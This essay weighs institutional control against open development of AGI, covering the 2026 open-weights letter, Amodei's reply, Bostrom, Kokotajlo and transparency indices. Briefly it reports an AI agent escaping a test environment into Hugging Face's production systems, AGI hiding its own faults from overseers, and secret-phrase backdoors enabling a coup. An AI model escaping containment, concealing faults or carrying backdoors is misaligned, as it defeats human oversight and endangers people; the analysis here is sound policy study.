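# Institutional control or open development of AGI: two schools of thought and their premises

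## The two positions and the arguments behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several large technology companies are trying to build one, and some also aim to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. People who expect these efforts to succeed disagree about who should build such systems and who may have them. Institutionalists want accountable bodies to develop AGI, with authority to test, restrict and stop it. Supporters of open transparency want developers to work in the open, with wide access and outside scrutiny as the main protection, because they distrust any small group that would hold such power alone.

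Much of the dispute concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A large model has billions of them, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access. Most of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are offered this way, which Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares to renting a car and never getting to look at the engine. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or Google's Gemma, is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Open source in the strict sense would also include the training data and the full training method. Transparency here means disclosing what a developer is building, what the system can do and how the company governs it. A developer can do this while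 keeping the weights private, and people in both camps want more of it.

### The exchange of July 2026

Both positions were debated publicly in July 2026. Earlier that month, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) described as a rival to the best American models. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, were still mostly closed, but their lead had shrunk to months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. On 20 July, according to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026), the Trump administration was showing signs that it might ban cutting-edge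 Chinese models, as parts of it had tried to do before.

Four days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), most signatories were chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms and venture funds, and five were model developers that already published weights. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August, and the August copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 names, not including Anthropic's.

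The signatories' case was mostly economic. They argued that startups, universities and public bodies could build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Competition would keep the gains from being concentrated in a few hands, and customers who ran a model on their own machines would not depend on a single supplier. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they denied that closed models are safe by default, because outsiders may not notice when one fails and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Nvidia and the other signatories also argued that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength. They wanted Washington to provide computing power for startups and researchers, support shared datasets and evaluation tools, and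 avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's site. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called such models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect US developers from competition without reducing the risk of a biological attack, because the people who plan such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more about an authoritarian government having stronger models than America's. Whether the weights are open hardly matters to that risk, he argued, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security police.

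He asked for other measures: that the US stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it crack down on industrial-scale distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which lets it catch up with far less computing power. He also wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The two sides agreed on whether to ban open weights, the question that had started the quarrel. Amodei also accepted much of the economic argument, and both he and the signatories favoured targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful distillation. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The second claim concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers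 or defenders more once it is widespread. Amodei's counter-example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years even in the best case. But the word "necessarily" was his. The signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they also stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

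According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. This is in some tension with Amodei's account but does not contradict his denial, because the limits on chips and distillation that he openly asked for are restrictions on Chinese rivals.

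Officials did not impose the ban. After the outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive, according to the same account. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing models before release is voluntary and that its terms do not restrict open models already released. In November officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had still taken no punitive action against the Chinese developers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

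Amodei and the signatories framed their arguments around models that companies already sell or give away, not AGI, and much of the letter concerns prices, suppliers and American competitiveness. Applying their arguments to AGI requires restating the premises for a system that can do most intellectual work, where both misuse and a monopoly could do more damage.

### The two arguments

The institutionalist argument, restated that way, runs as follows.

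1. AGI would enable mass harm, whether because people misuse it or because it escapes their control.
2. Nobody can recall released weights, and nobody can reliably monitor or restrict what their holders do with them.
3. An identifiable body that keeps the weights can test the system before use, monitor its use and stop it.
4. Governments, courts and independent evaluators can hold such a body to account.
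5. Therefore accountable bodies should develop AGI and decide who may use it.

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests a model or inspects the developer's safety work. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Unlike misuse, it can happen without anyone intending harm.

The July signatories grant the premise about recall, so an opponent has to dispute another premise, most obviously the one about harm. The case against releasing a model depends on its marginal risk, the risk the release adds to what people could already do without it. If an equally capable model is already free to download, keeping another one closed prevents little. The argument therefore also assumes something its numbered steps leave out, that the accountable bodies can keep everyone else from releasing an equal system.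 Amodei recognizes this problem. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part, which he thinks possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. If he is wrong about that, institutionalist rules bind only the developers who were willing to obey them.

Holding the weights does not guarantee control either. In July an AI agent built on OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts thousands of AI models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* treats the break-in as a test of Amodei's argument about open weights. That reading is odd because, as Shivam points out, the model involved was closed. If anything, the incident tests the premise that an identifiable developer can monitor and stop what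 it builds.

The open-transparency argument starts from a different danger.

1. AGI in the hands of a few is itself a grave danger, whoever the few are.
2. Outsiders cannot check what they cannot see.
3. Wide access strengthens scrutiny and defence more than it strengthens attack.
4. Rival holders of AGI check one another more durably than rules do, because a sole holder could rewrite the rules or ignore them.
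5. Therefore developers should build AGI in the open, with wide access and outside scrutiny as the main protection.

The first danger on this list is concentration of power, in which a few people or institutions gain decisive economic, political or military capacity with few checks on it. People in this camp differ on who those few might be. The July signatories worried about a small number of AI providers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that government could use control over models to interfere with people's access to information.

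The need for outside inspection does not by itself justify releasing a model's weights, because a developer could let a few hundred qualified outsiders examine the model properly without giving the weights to everyone. The argument for release also depends on the claim that access helps defenders more than attackers. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation gives a common defence of that claim: everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, and that also lets people fix them. This is true for a company that wants to secure its own copy, but an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the unpatched version.

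The claim about rival holders also tacitly assumes that those who obtain the weights can run them. Some open-weight models already need specialised hardware. If only a few firms or states can afford to run AGI at scale, publishing the weights may produce fewer rivals than advocates of openness hope.

Many people accept the opening premises of both lists, that AGI could enable mass harm and that a monopoly on it could be a disaster. They still disagree about whether institutions can control AGI while staying accountable, and whether wide access would protect people or arm their attackers.

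### Where the positions come from

The institutionalist position has its model in the early atomic age. In 1946 advisers to the US State Department proposed, in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that an international authority own the world's uranium and run the dangerous parts of nuclear work. Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union would not accept it, and the authority never came into being. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much weaker role. Its inspectors check what states do with their own nuclear material. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed a similar international agency for superintelligence that could inspect the largest projects and require audits.

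The analogy is weakest where the open-transparency camp would press it. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is scarce and heavy, but model weights are a file that can be copied. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the supply of advanced chips, which is where Amodei wants the controls.

The other camp draws on the history of software. The July letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, though they called their work "free software"; the term "open source" dates from 1998. Richard Stallman, who announced the GNU project in 1983, argued that users should be free to study, change and share a program. The argument that openness makes software safer, because many readers find more flaws than a few, gained support later and applies only partly to AI. Programmers can read source code and distribute a fix, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way, and a fixed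 model does not replace the copies that other people have already downloaded and altered.

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI, in 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015 encouraged its researchers to publish and called for AI to be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded the company to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI now keeps most of its models closed and has proposed an international authority over superintelligence, but it has also signed a letter praising open weights.

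### Labels, and the views they leave out

Each name covers a family of views, and OpenAI is not unusual in holding neither in pure form. About two days after OpenAI joined the open-weights letter, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal that Willison sets beside the July exchange. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei was also among the 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed it. Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. Hedlin grants that open-weight models pose special safety problems but concludes that the US should make safer ones a national priority, because otherwise it will cede the field to China.

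Neither family includes the people who think that nobody should build AGI. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks. Justen quotes him in 1998 as wanting to reach the singularity, the point of runaway technological progress, as fast as possible, but by 2023 he was writing that "we need to shut it all down." Institutionalists want a body that can stop a project, but that body can also approve one. Yudkowsky wants the work to end, and in his view licensing AGI projects and releasing models for public download both allow it to continue.

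One also cannot infer a person's position from what they expect AI to do. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain a large enough lead to neutralise everyone else's defences with little effort. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or become permanently powerless. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of the work that people do, while states and markets continue in recognisable form.

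The dominance doctrine can support either control or openness. Some who hold it want a coalition of democracies to develop AGI first and then press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime, which is an institutionalist programme. But OpenAI started out open because it feared a single winner. Amadori and colleagues describe how even a winning democracy might fall to a "snap coup", in which an engineer or an intruder plants a backdoor in the system and uses it to subvert the state. The replacement doctrine is just as divided. It includes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm signed the July letter and who opposes most regulation, and people who fear mass unemployment, manipulation and automated decisions for which nobody is accountable, all of which are reasons to want a regulator.

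Of the three doctrines, extinction is the most closely tied to one position, institutional control, because people who think a system is uncontrollable are unlikely to want it widely copied. Even so, Musk co-founded OpenAI on the open model, signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI experiments, and runs SpaceX, which signed the open-weights letter. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines: his essay on export controls under dominance, his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (including misuse) under extinction, and his essay on the benefits of AI under replacement. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines.

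A person's doctrine does affect which premises matter most. If the dominance doctrine is right, the outcome depends mainly on who first holds AGI and whether anyone can restrain them. If the extinction doctrine is right, the power to stop matters more than who owns AGI. If the replacement doctrine is right, the premises about mass harm and about AGI in few hands are both weaker, and the dispute becomes more like an ordinary one about competition and regulation.

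### Who gains

A company's business model largely predicts its view of open weights, as Axios observed during the July exchange. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini adds that users of open models could become its main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce their dependence on its chips. Replit, a signatory that builds its service on other companies' models, wants those models to be cheap. The sums are large enough to matter to the closed developers. According to Cybernews, the European online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

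OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says he thinks many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are vulnerable and have no great barrier against cheaper competitors. A rule that burdened open-weight rivals would help these companies whatever the motive behind it. These commercial interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence on safety from people who don't sell chips or AI subscriptions.

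Commercial interest does not explain every signature, since OpenAI backed the letter even though it stood to lose from cheap open models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models can be sold. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. However, OpenAI and Google did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July with many of the same companies. Joining the alliance as a founding member involved more than signing a letter, as those members were contributing their own security tools and research.

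## What can be opened, and to whom

OpenAI could praise open weights and still keep its best models closed partly because "openness" covers several things. Access means that outsiders can use, run, inspect or change the weights, training code, data or research methods themselves. Disclosure, or transparency, means only that the developer tells outsiders about them, including how the safety tests went and who decided to go ahead.

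Anyone who has the weights can test a developer's claims without asking permission, but can also misuse the model. A report alone enables far less damage, but its readers have to trust whoever wrote it. A developer can disclose a lot while keeping the weights private, or release the weights and disclose very little.

### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". A project can be more or less open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Reddel's bachelor's thesis, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (2020), sorted a longer version of this list into "technical" and "strategic" openness. That division is close to the one between access and disclosure, but not identical. Reddel counts safety techniques as part of technical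 openness, for instance, though a developer can share one by describing it.

Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness in the near term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them puts existing techniques to use sooner. He was less sure about periods long enough for new research. If every developer had to publish, companies would profit less from their ideas and might do less research. But a single laboratory that chose to publish would mostly preserve its competitors' incentives, and he thought it would probably speed up progress. He expected faster progress to be good on balance over this period, largely because past technology had been.

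For the long term, he asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

Bostrom argued that sharing code and science hurts control mainly because it makes the race closer and leaves the leader no time to pause for safety work. But sharing also lets outsiders examine the system. Although outsiders who can make a system safer can usually make it more powerful too, Bostrom gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Outsiders also have less of a private stake in the system's performance, so they may spend more of their effort on safety, which benefits everyone.

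On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI. It also makes a "singleton" less likely, Bostrom's term for a world with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top. He thought losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic, because if some future weapon is cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against, someone in a world of many independent powers will eventually use it. He therefore judged the political effect of a closer race to be negative overall for reducing existential risk. Someone who fears a world authority more than such a weapon could accept every step of his analysis and still judge the effect to be positive.

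The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of humanity dies each year, so people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want superintelligence early, and openness may bring it sooner. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about the total risk of reaching it.

Bostrom's long-term verdicts on the separate kinds of openness were clearer than his overall one:

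- **Safety techniques:** He considered sharing them unambiguously good, so long as it does not reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance:** He generally welcomed openness here, because rivals who expect to gain from a competitor's success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Capabilities:** He saw a mixed effect. Disclosure helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race, and it shows a government when to take a project over.
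- **Science and source code:** He thought the costs low while advanced AI is far off, because the information would spread anyway, and higher near the end.

The last verdict suggests starting open and closing later. But Bostrom saw that a project free to close later has not committed itself to sharing anything. OpenAI, which did close, is an example.

His list does not include weights. He expected that if all developers had the same code, differences in computing power and data would still separate them. Developers produce weights by using computing power to train a model on data, so anyone who downloads the weights can skip most of that training. His worry about late openness therefore applies more strongly to weights than to code.

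### Grades of access

A developer can also choose how much access to give, and to whom.

| Grade | What outsiders get | What they can check | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers from a model on the developer's machines | Its behaviour, within the developer's filters | Monitor, refuse or cut off any user |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A way to train the model further without seeing the weights | How easily its behaviour changes | The same |
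| Vetted access | A stronger or less restricted model, for approved people | Abilities that the public version lacks or refuses to use | Choose, monitor and drop users |
| Open weights | The trained model | Its behaviour and inner workings, without permission | Nothing about copies already made |
| Full release | Weights, code, training data and method | Also how the developer made it | Nothing about copies already made |

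Safety researchers outside the companies mostly work with the hosted grades. *Model access for third-parties*, a post of July 2026, warns of a growing "model access gap" between a laboratory's employees and everyone else. It treats closing that gap as a top priority for outside safety work over the next 6 to 12 months, because outsiders could then direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making things go well. A commenter on the post expects companies to want systems that stay secure even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access, which they could also use to offer outsiders fine-tuning at little extra risk. This is a forecast about incentives, though, and companies disclosed little about such access in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish. Five disclosed a scheme for giving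 outside researchers credits to use their models, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they grant specialised access and to how many users.

Full release is rare. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI that requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of 16 notable open releases, none of which met this requirement. Even when the weights are released, the licence may restrict their use. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), the licence for the French company Mistral's Medium 3.5 includes an exception based on revenue.

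There are exceptions outside Mozilla's sixteen. Tech.eu reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. On 3 September 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with the code, training data and methodology. The university calls this the largest fully open release in AI history, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. These projects show that a developer can publish everything, at least when it does not depend on selling the model.

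### What an outsider can check

**Open weights, undisclosed training data.** Most leading open-weight models fit this description. An outsider can run any test, repeat it on exactly the same model, and fine-tune a copy to see whether harmful abilities appear once the refusals are trained away. Nobody can quietly change the model between tests, as a company can with a hosted one. But the outsider can't find out with any confidence what the model was trained on. High scores may mean only that the developer trained the model on the test questions, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed this overlap. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase could also go undetected through extensive testing by people who don't know the phrase. The outsider also can't learn from the weights what the developer knew when it released them, or whether it keeps a stronger model for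 itself.

A developer can keep a model's weights closed but publish a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Outsiders can check whether the conclusion follows, whether the tests cover the dangers that matter and whether the developer has kept its earlier promises. But they can't check whether the developer reported the test results accurately or left out bad ones. Using the hosted model helps a little, but its filters may hide the abilities in question. A safety case is therefore much more informative if an independent evaluator has had enough access to repeat the main tests. In 2025, IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

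The public can check almost nothing about a secret state project. People might infer its size from chip purchases, electricity use or the disappearance of well-known researchers from public work, but none of these would reveal what the system can do or what the state wants it for. The state could give access to inspectors with security clearance or to a legislative committee. An institutionalist might consider that accountable, but a supporter of open transparency would ask who oversees the inspectors.

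OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers in late 2026. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Approved customers can judge the model well because an engineer can usually confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it. Everyone else has to trust OpenAI to choose the customers fairly and to notice if one of them uses the model for attacks.

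A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about secrecy, discussed below, argues that any programme of this kind creates a self-selected group who can use the technology almost with impunity. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objects on economic grounds in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He argues that a frontier model earns good margins only for a short time before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access." His objection applies much more to restricting a company's main model than to restricting a specialised one like GPT-6 Cyber.

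### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that secrecy is the likely default for AGI even if a company builds it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stay quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and being shut down. AGI would also make secrecy easier, since a project that automates its research needs fewer people who might talk. He thinks the leaders would still tell the White House, because a president who is already in on the project will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

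Kokotajlo's first objection to this is that few people could catch a mistake. A few dozen employees would judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Engineers can notice and fix most faults in an AI, but he fears those that lead the system to stop anyone from noticing them. Once the system is more capable than its overseers, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result is an AGI that lacks the goals its makers intended, while they believe it has them.

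More reviewers would probably find more faults, but it is less clear that anyone would act on their findings. Kokotajlo concedes that even under his proposals, the same small and biased group would make the decisions. He hopes to change the arguments they hear before they decide.

His next premise is that insiders would be tempted to misuse an AGI that obeyed them. A handful of people could use it to take over the government, or do something less extreme but still bad. He imagines leaders who fear a trial over earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid one. He used to think the answer was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

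A commenter replies that disclosure would not spread power, because power lies with whoever chooses the AI's goals, and telling the president about the project would pass it to the president. The commenter argues that giving everyone the choice would not work either, because nobody has a reliable way to combine a whole population's preferences. Knowing about a project is not the same as controlling it, but disclosure does make a seizure of power harder, because legislators, courts and employees can't resist one that they don't know is under way.

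The last premise is that secrecy would fail against the people it is meant to stop. Kokotajlo once believed that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which he says hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since the War Department briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. Most members, though, voted money for a project they knew nothing about.

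If he is right about this, most of the drawbacks Bostrom sees in disclosing capabilities disappear, while the benefit of letting society prepare remains.

Kokotajlo does not conclude that developers should release everything. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people in charge, and he wants scientists to study those systems, but he doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. He is less confident in his specific proposals, which are these:

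- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its models passed a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment, and its employees could criticise it without getting approval first.

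He estimates that this would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety case and the models. The package includes both disclosure and access for ten thousand researchers. That access is a wide version of the vetted grade, and it would let outsiders test the claims in the safety case.

The main objection in the comments is that all this would speed up competitors. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn a lot from a published result. It would show rivals which research works and help them raise money, and access to the model would let them distil it. Another commenter adds that careless companies may also be the worst at keeping secrets, in which case compulsory openness would mostly help them catch up with careful ones.

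One commenter replies that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already. The public knows less, and without a credible source anyone can dismiss a warning as hype. The commenter also argues that a smaller lead matters for safety only if companies would use a larger lead to improve safety. On misuse, the proposal's defenders answer that ten thousand known researchers are much easier to monitor than the public.

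The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the package than others. A rival would learn little from a safety case about how to build the system. It could learn what is possible from benchmark results, and wide access to the model would give it something to copy. A government worried about leaks could therefore require the safety case without requiring wide access, but outsiders would then have no good way to check whether the safety case was true.

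### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure disclosure by AI companies. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. For the third and latest edition, of December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each company's flagship model and gave a point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 covered what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 covered its use after release.

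The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports, half as many as the year before. They compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every answer, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

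The index's average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI announced the new results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a title stronger than the averages alone can support. Much of the 2024 rise came from a change of method that let companies publish new information in reports written for the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the team raised the bar for several questions in 2025. The team also added four companies and kept only nine of the 100 questions the same. Specific reversals are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions alone seem unlikely to explain drops that large, since Amazon's score fell by only two points.

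Developers of open-weight flagships disclosed more on average, scoring about 50 against 35 for the closed ones, as calculated from the published group averages. But IBM accounts for most of the difference, and without it the open developers average about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30, below the closed developers.

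The scores by topic show what the influential open developers left out. These are the shares of available points that some of the companies earned:

| Topic | Alibaba (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) | IBM (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
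| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% | 100% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored well on facts that anyone could learn from the released files, such as a model's size and architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI scored much better than those three on risks and safeguards, which a developer has to explain in words. The scores are for the flagship models of May 2025, and they measure whether a company published information, not whether the information was true.

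Companies in both camps disclosed little about their data. Eight of the 13 scored zero for describing its properties, and Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason not to disclose. Commercial pressure can't fully explain the secrecy, since IBM answered every question about what went into its model and still sells it.

An open-weight developer can't watch what people do with their own copies of its model, which partly excuses its low score on monitoring. But most of the monitoring questions cover things it could still do, such as telling outsiders how to report a flaw, promising not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and publishing the serious incidents it hears about.

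## Who should have authority over AGI, and what makes it legitimate

A developer that discloses everything must still decide whether to train its next system and whether to release it, unless someone else decides for it. Institutionalists want an institution to make these decisions, meaning a body with rules, powers and someone to answer to. A company qualifies, since it has a charter, controls its own machines and answers to its shareholders and the courts. So does a regulator, a government laboratory or a treaty organisation.

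Institutional control can be shared among several parties. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now act as centres of power alongside people, the state and enterprises. It proposes spreading authority as a federal constitution does, so that each of the four can check the others. The plan relies on the institutions of liberal democracies, and the paper leaves authoritarian states to a separate inquiry. That is a large omission, because a rival AGI project is most likely to come from China.

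### Four forms of control

Most proposals for controlling the development of AGI take one of four forms.

| Form | Who decides | Who can stop the work | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed competing companies | Each company, within the terms of its licence | The regulator and courts of the country where it works | Shareholders and customers, and the state through tax |
| One national project | The government, mainly its executive branch | The head of government; legislators and judges if they know enough | That country's government and citizens |
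| International body | Member states | The members jointly, or any one of them if each has a veto | Member states, on terms they negotiate |
| Open global investment | Company directors, whom the shareholders elect | The host government, and perhaps a group of other governments | Shareholders around the world, and the host state through tax |

Under licensing, companies still compete but need permission. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a strict version in which companies could train or run frontier models only at certified national centres, with monitoring while the models ran. A regulator can stop a company in its own territory but not one abroad, so developers have a reason to move to whichever country has the loosest rules. Voluntary restraint does not help much either. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom,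 2025) points out that if one company refuses to sell a product it considers harmful, a competitor may sell it instead.

A national project, which its advocates usually model on the Manhattan Project, would remove domestic competition, and the government could order the work to stop. But nobody outside the country would have a say, which for a US project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people, by Bostrom's count. He adds that even this figure assumes Americans would keep democratic control of the project, which he does not take for granted.

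International proposals differ mainly in whether an international body would build AGI or regulate others who build it. A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the places where they train models and require live technical reports. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be a joint project that its member states pay for and run. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

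Bostrom doubts that a joint laboratory could keep its secrets with staff from all over the world, or keep up with companies. It would also still have rivals. He gives the example of Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite consortium whose members had votes in proportion to their investment and use of the system. Intelsat paid its members a return, but the Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing network. The consortium proposal addresses this by banning all other projects. But most of its protection against a race would come from the ban, which willing states could agree to without building a laboratory together.

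### Open global investment

Bostrom's own proposal would leave AGI with companies but invite the whole world to own them. "Open" refers to the shares here. Investors would get votes and profits, but they would not get the weights. The proposal has five elements:

- People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI.
- The host government commits itself not to seize the companies, and legal and technical obstacles make it hard to break that promise.
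- The companies govern themselves more strictly than ordinary large firms, for example with boards that meet more often and have their own means of oversight.
- The host government sets the safety rules, and may enter a partnership with the companies.
- States add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

His case for it is mostly practical. Company law and property rights already exist, while a treaty organisation could take years to set up. Foreign powers that own part of a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. As of June 2025 he thought the existing industry already came fairly close to the model, and he offers it partly as a reason not to nationalise.

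He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the world's share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, and that a US project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. These figures measure ownership, and control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, an AGI company issues ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If the founders' shares made up 1 per cent of all shares, they would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that, ideally, both votes and profits would be widely spread.

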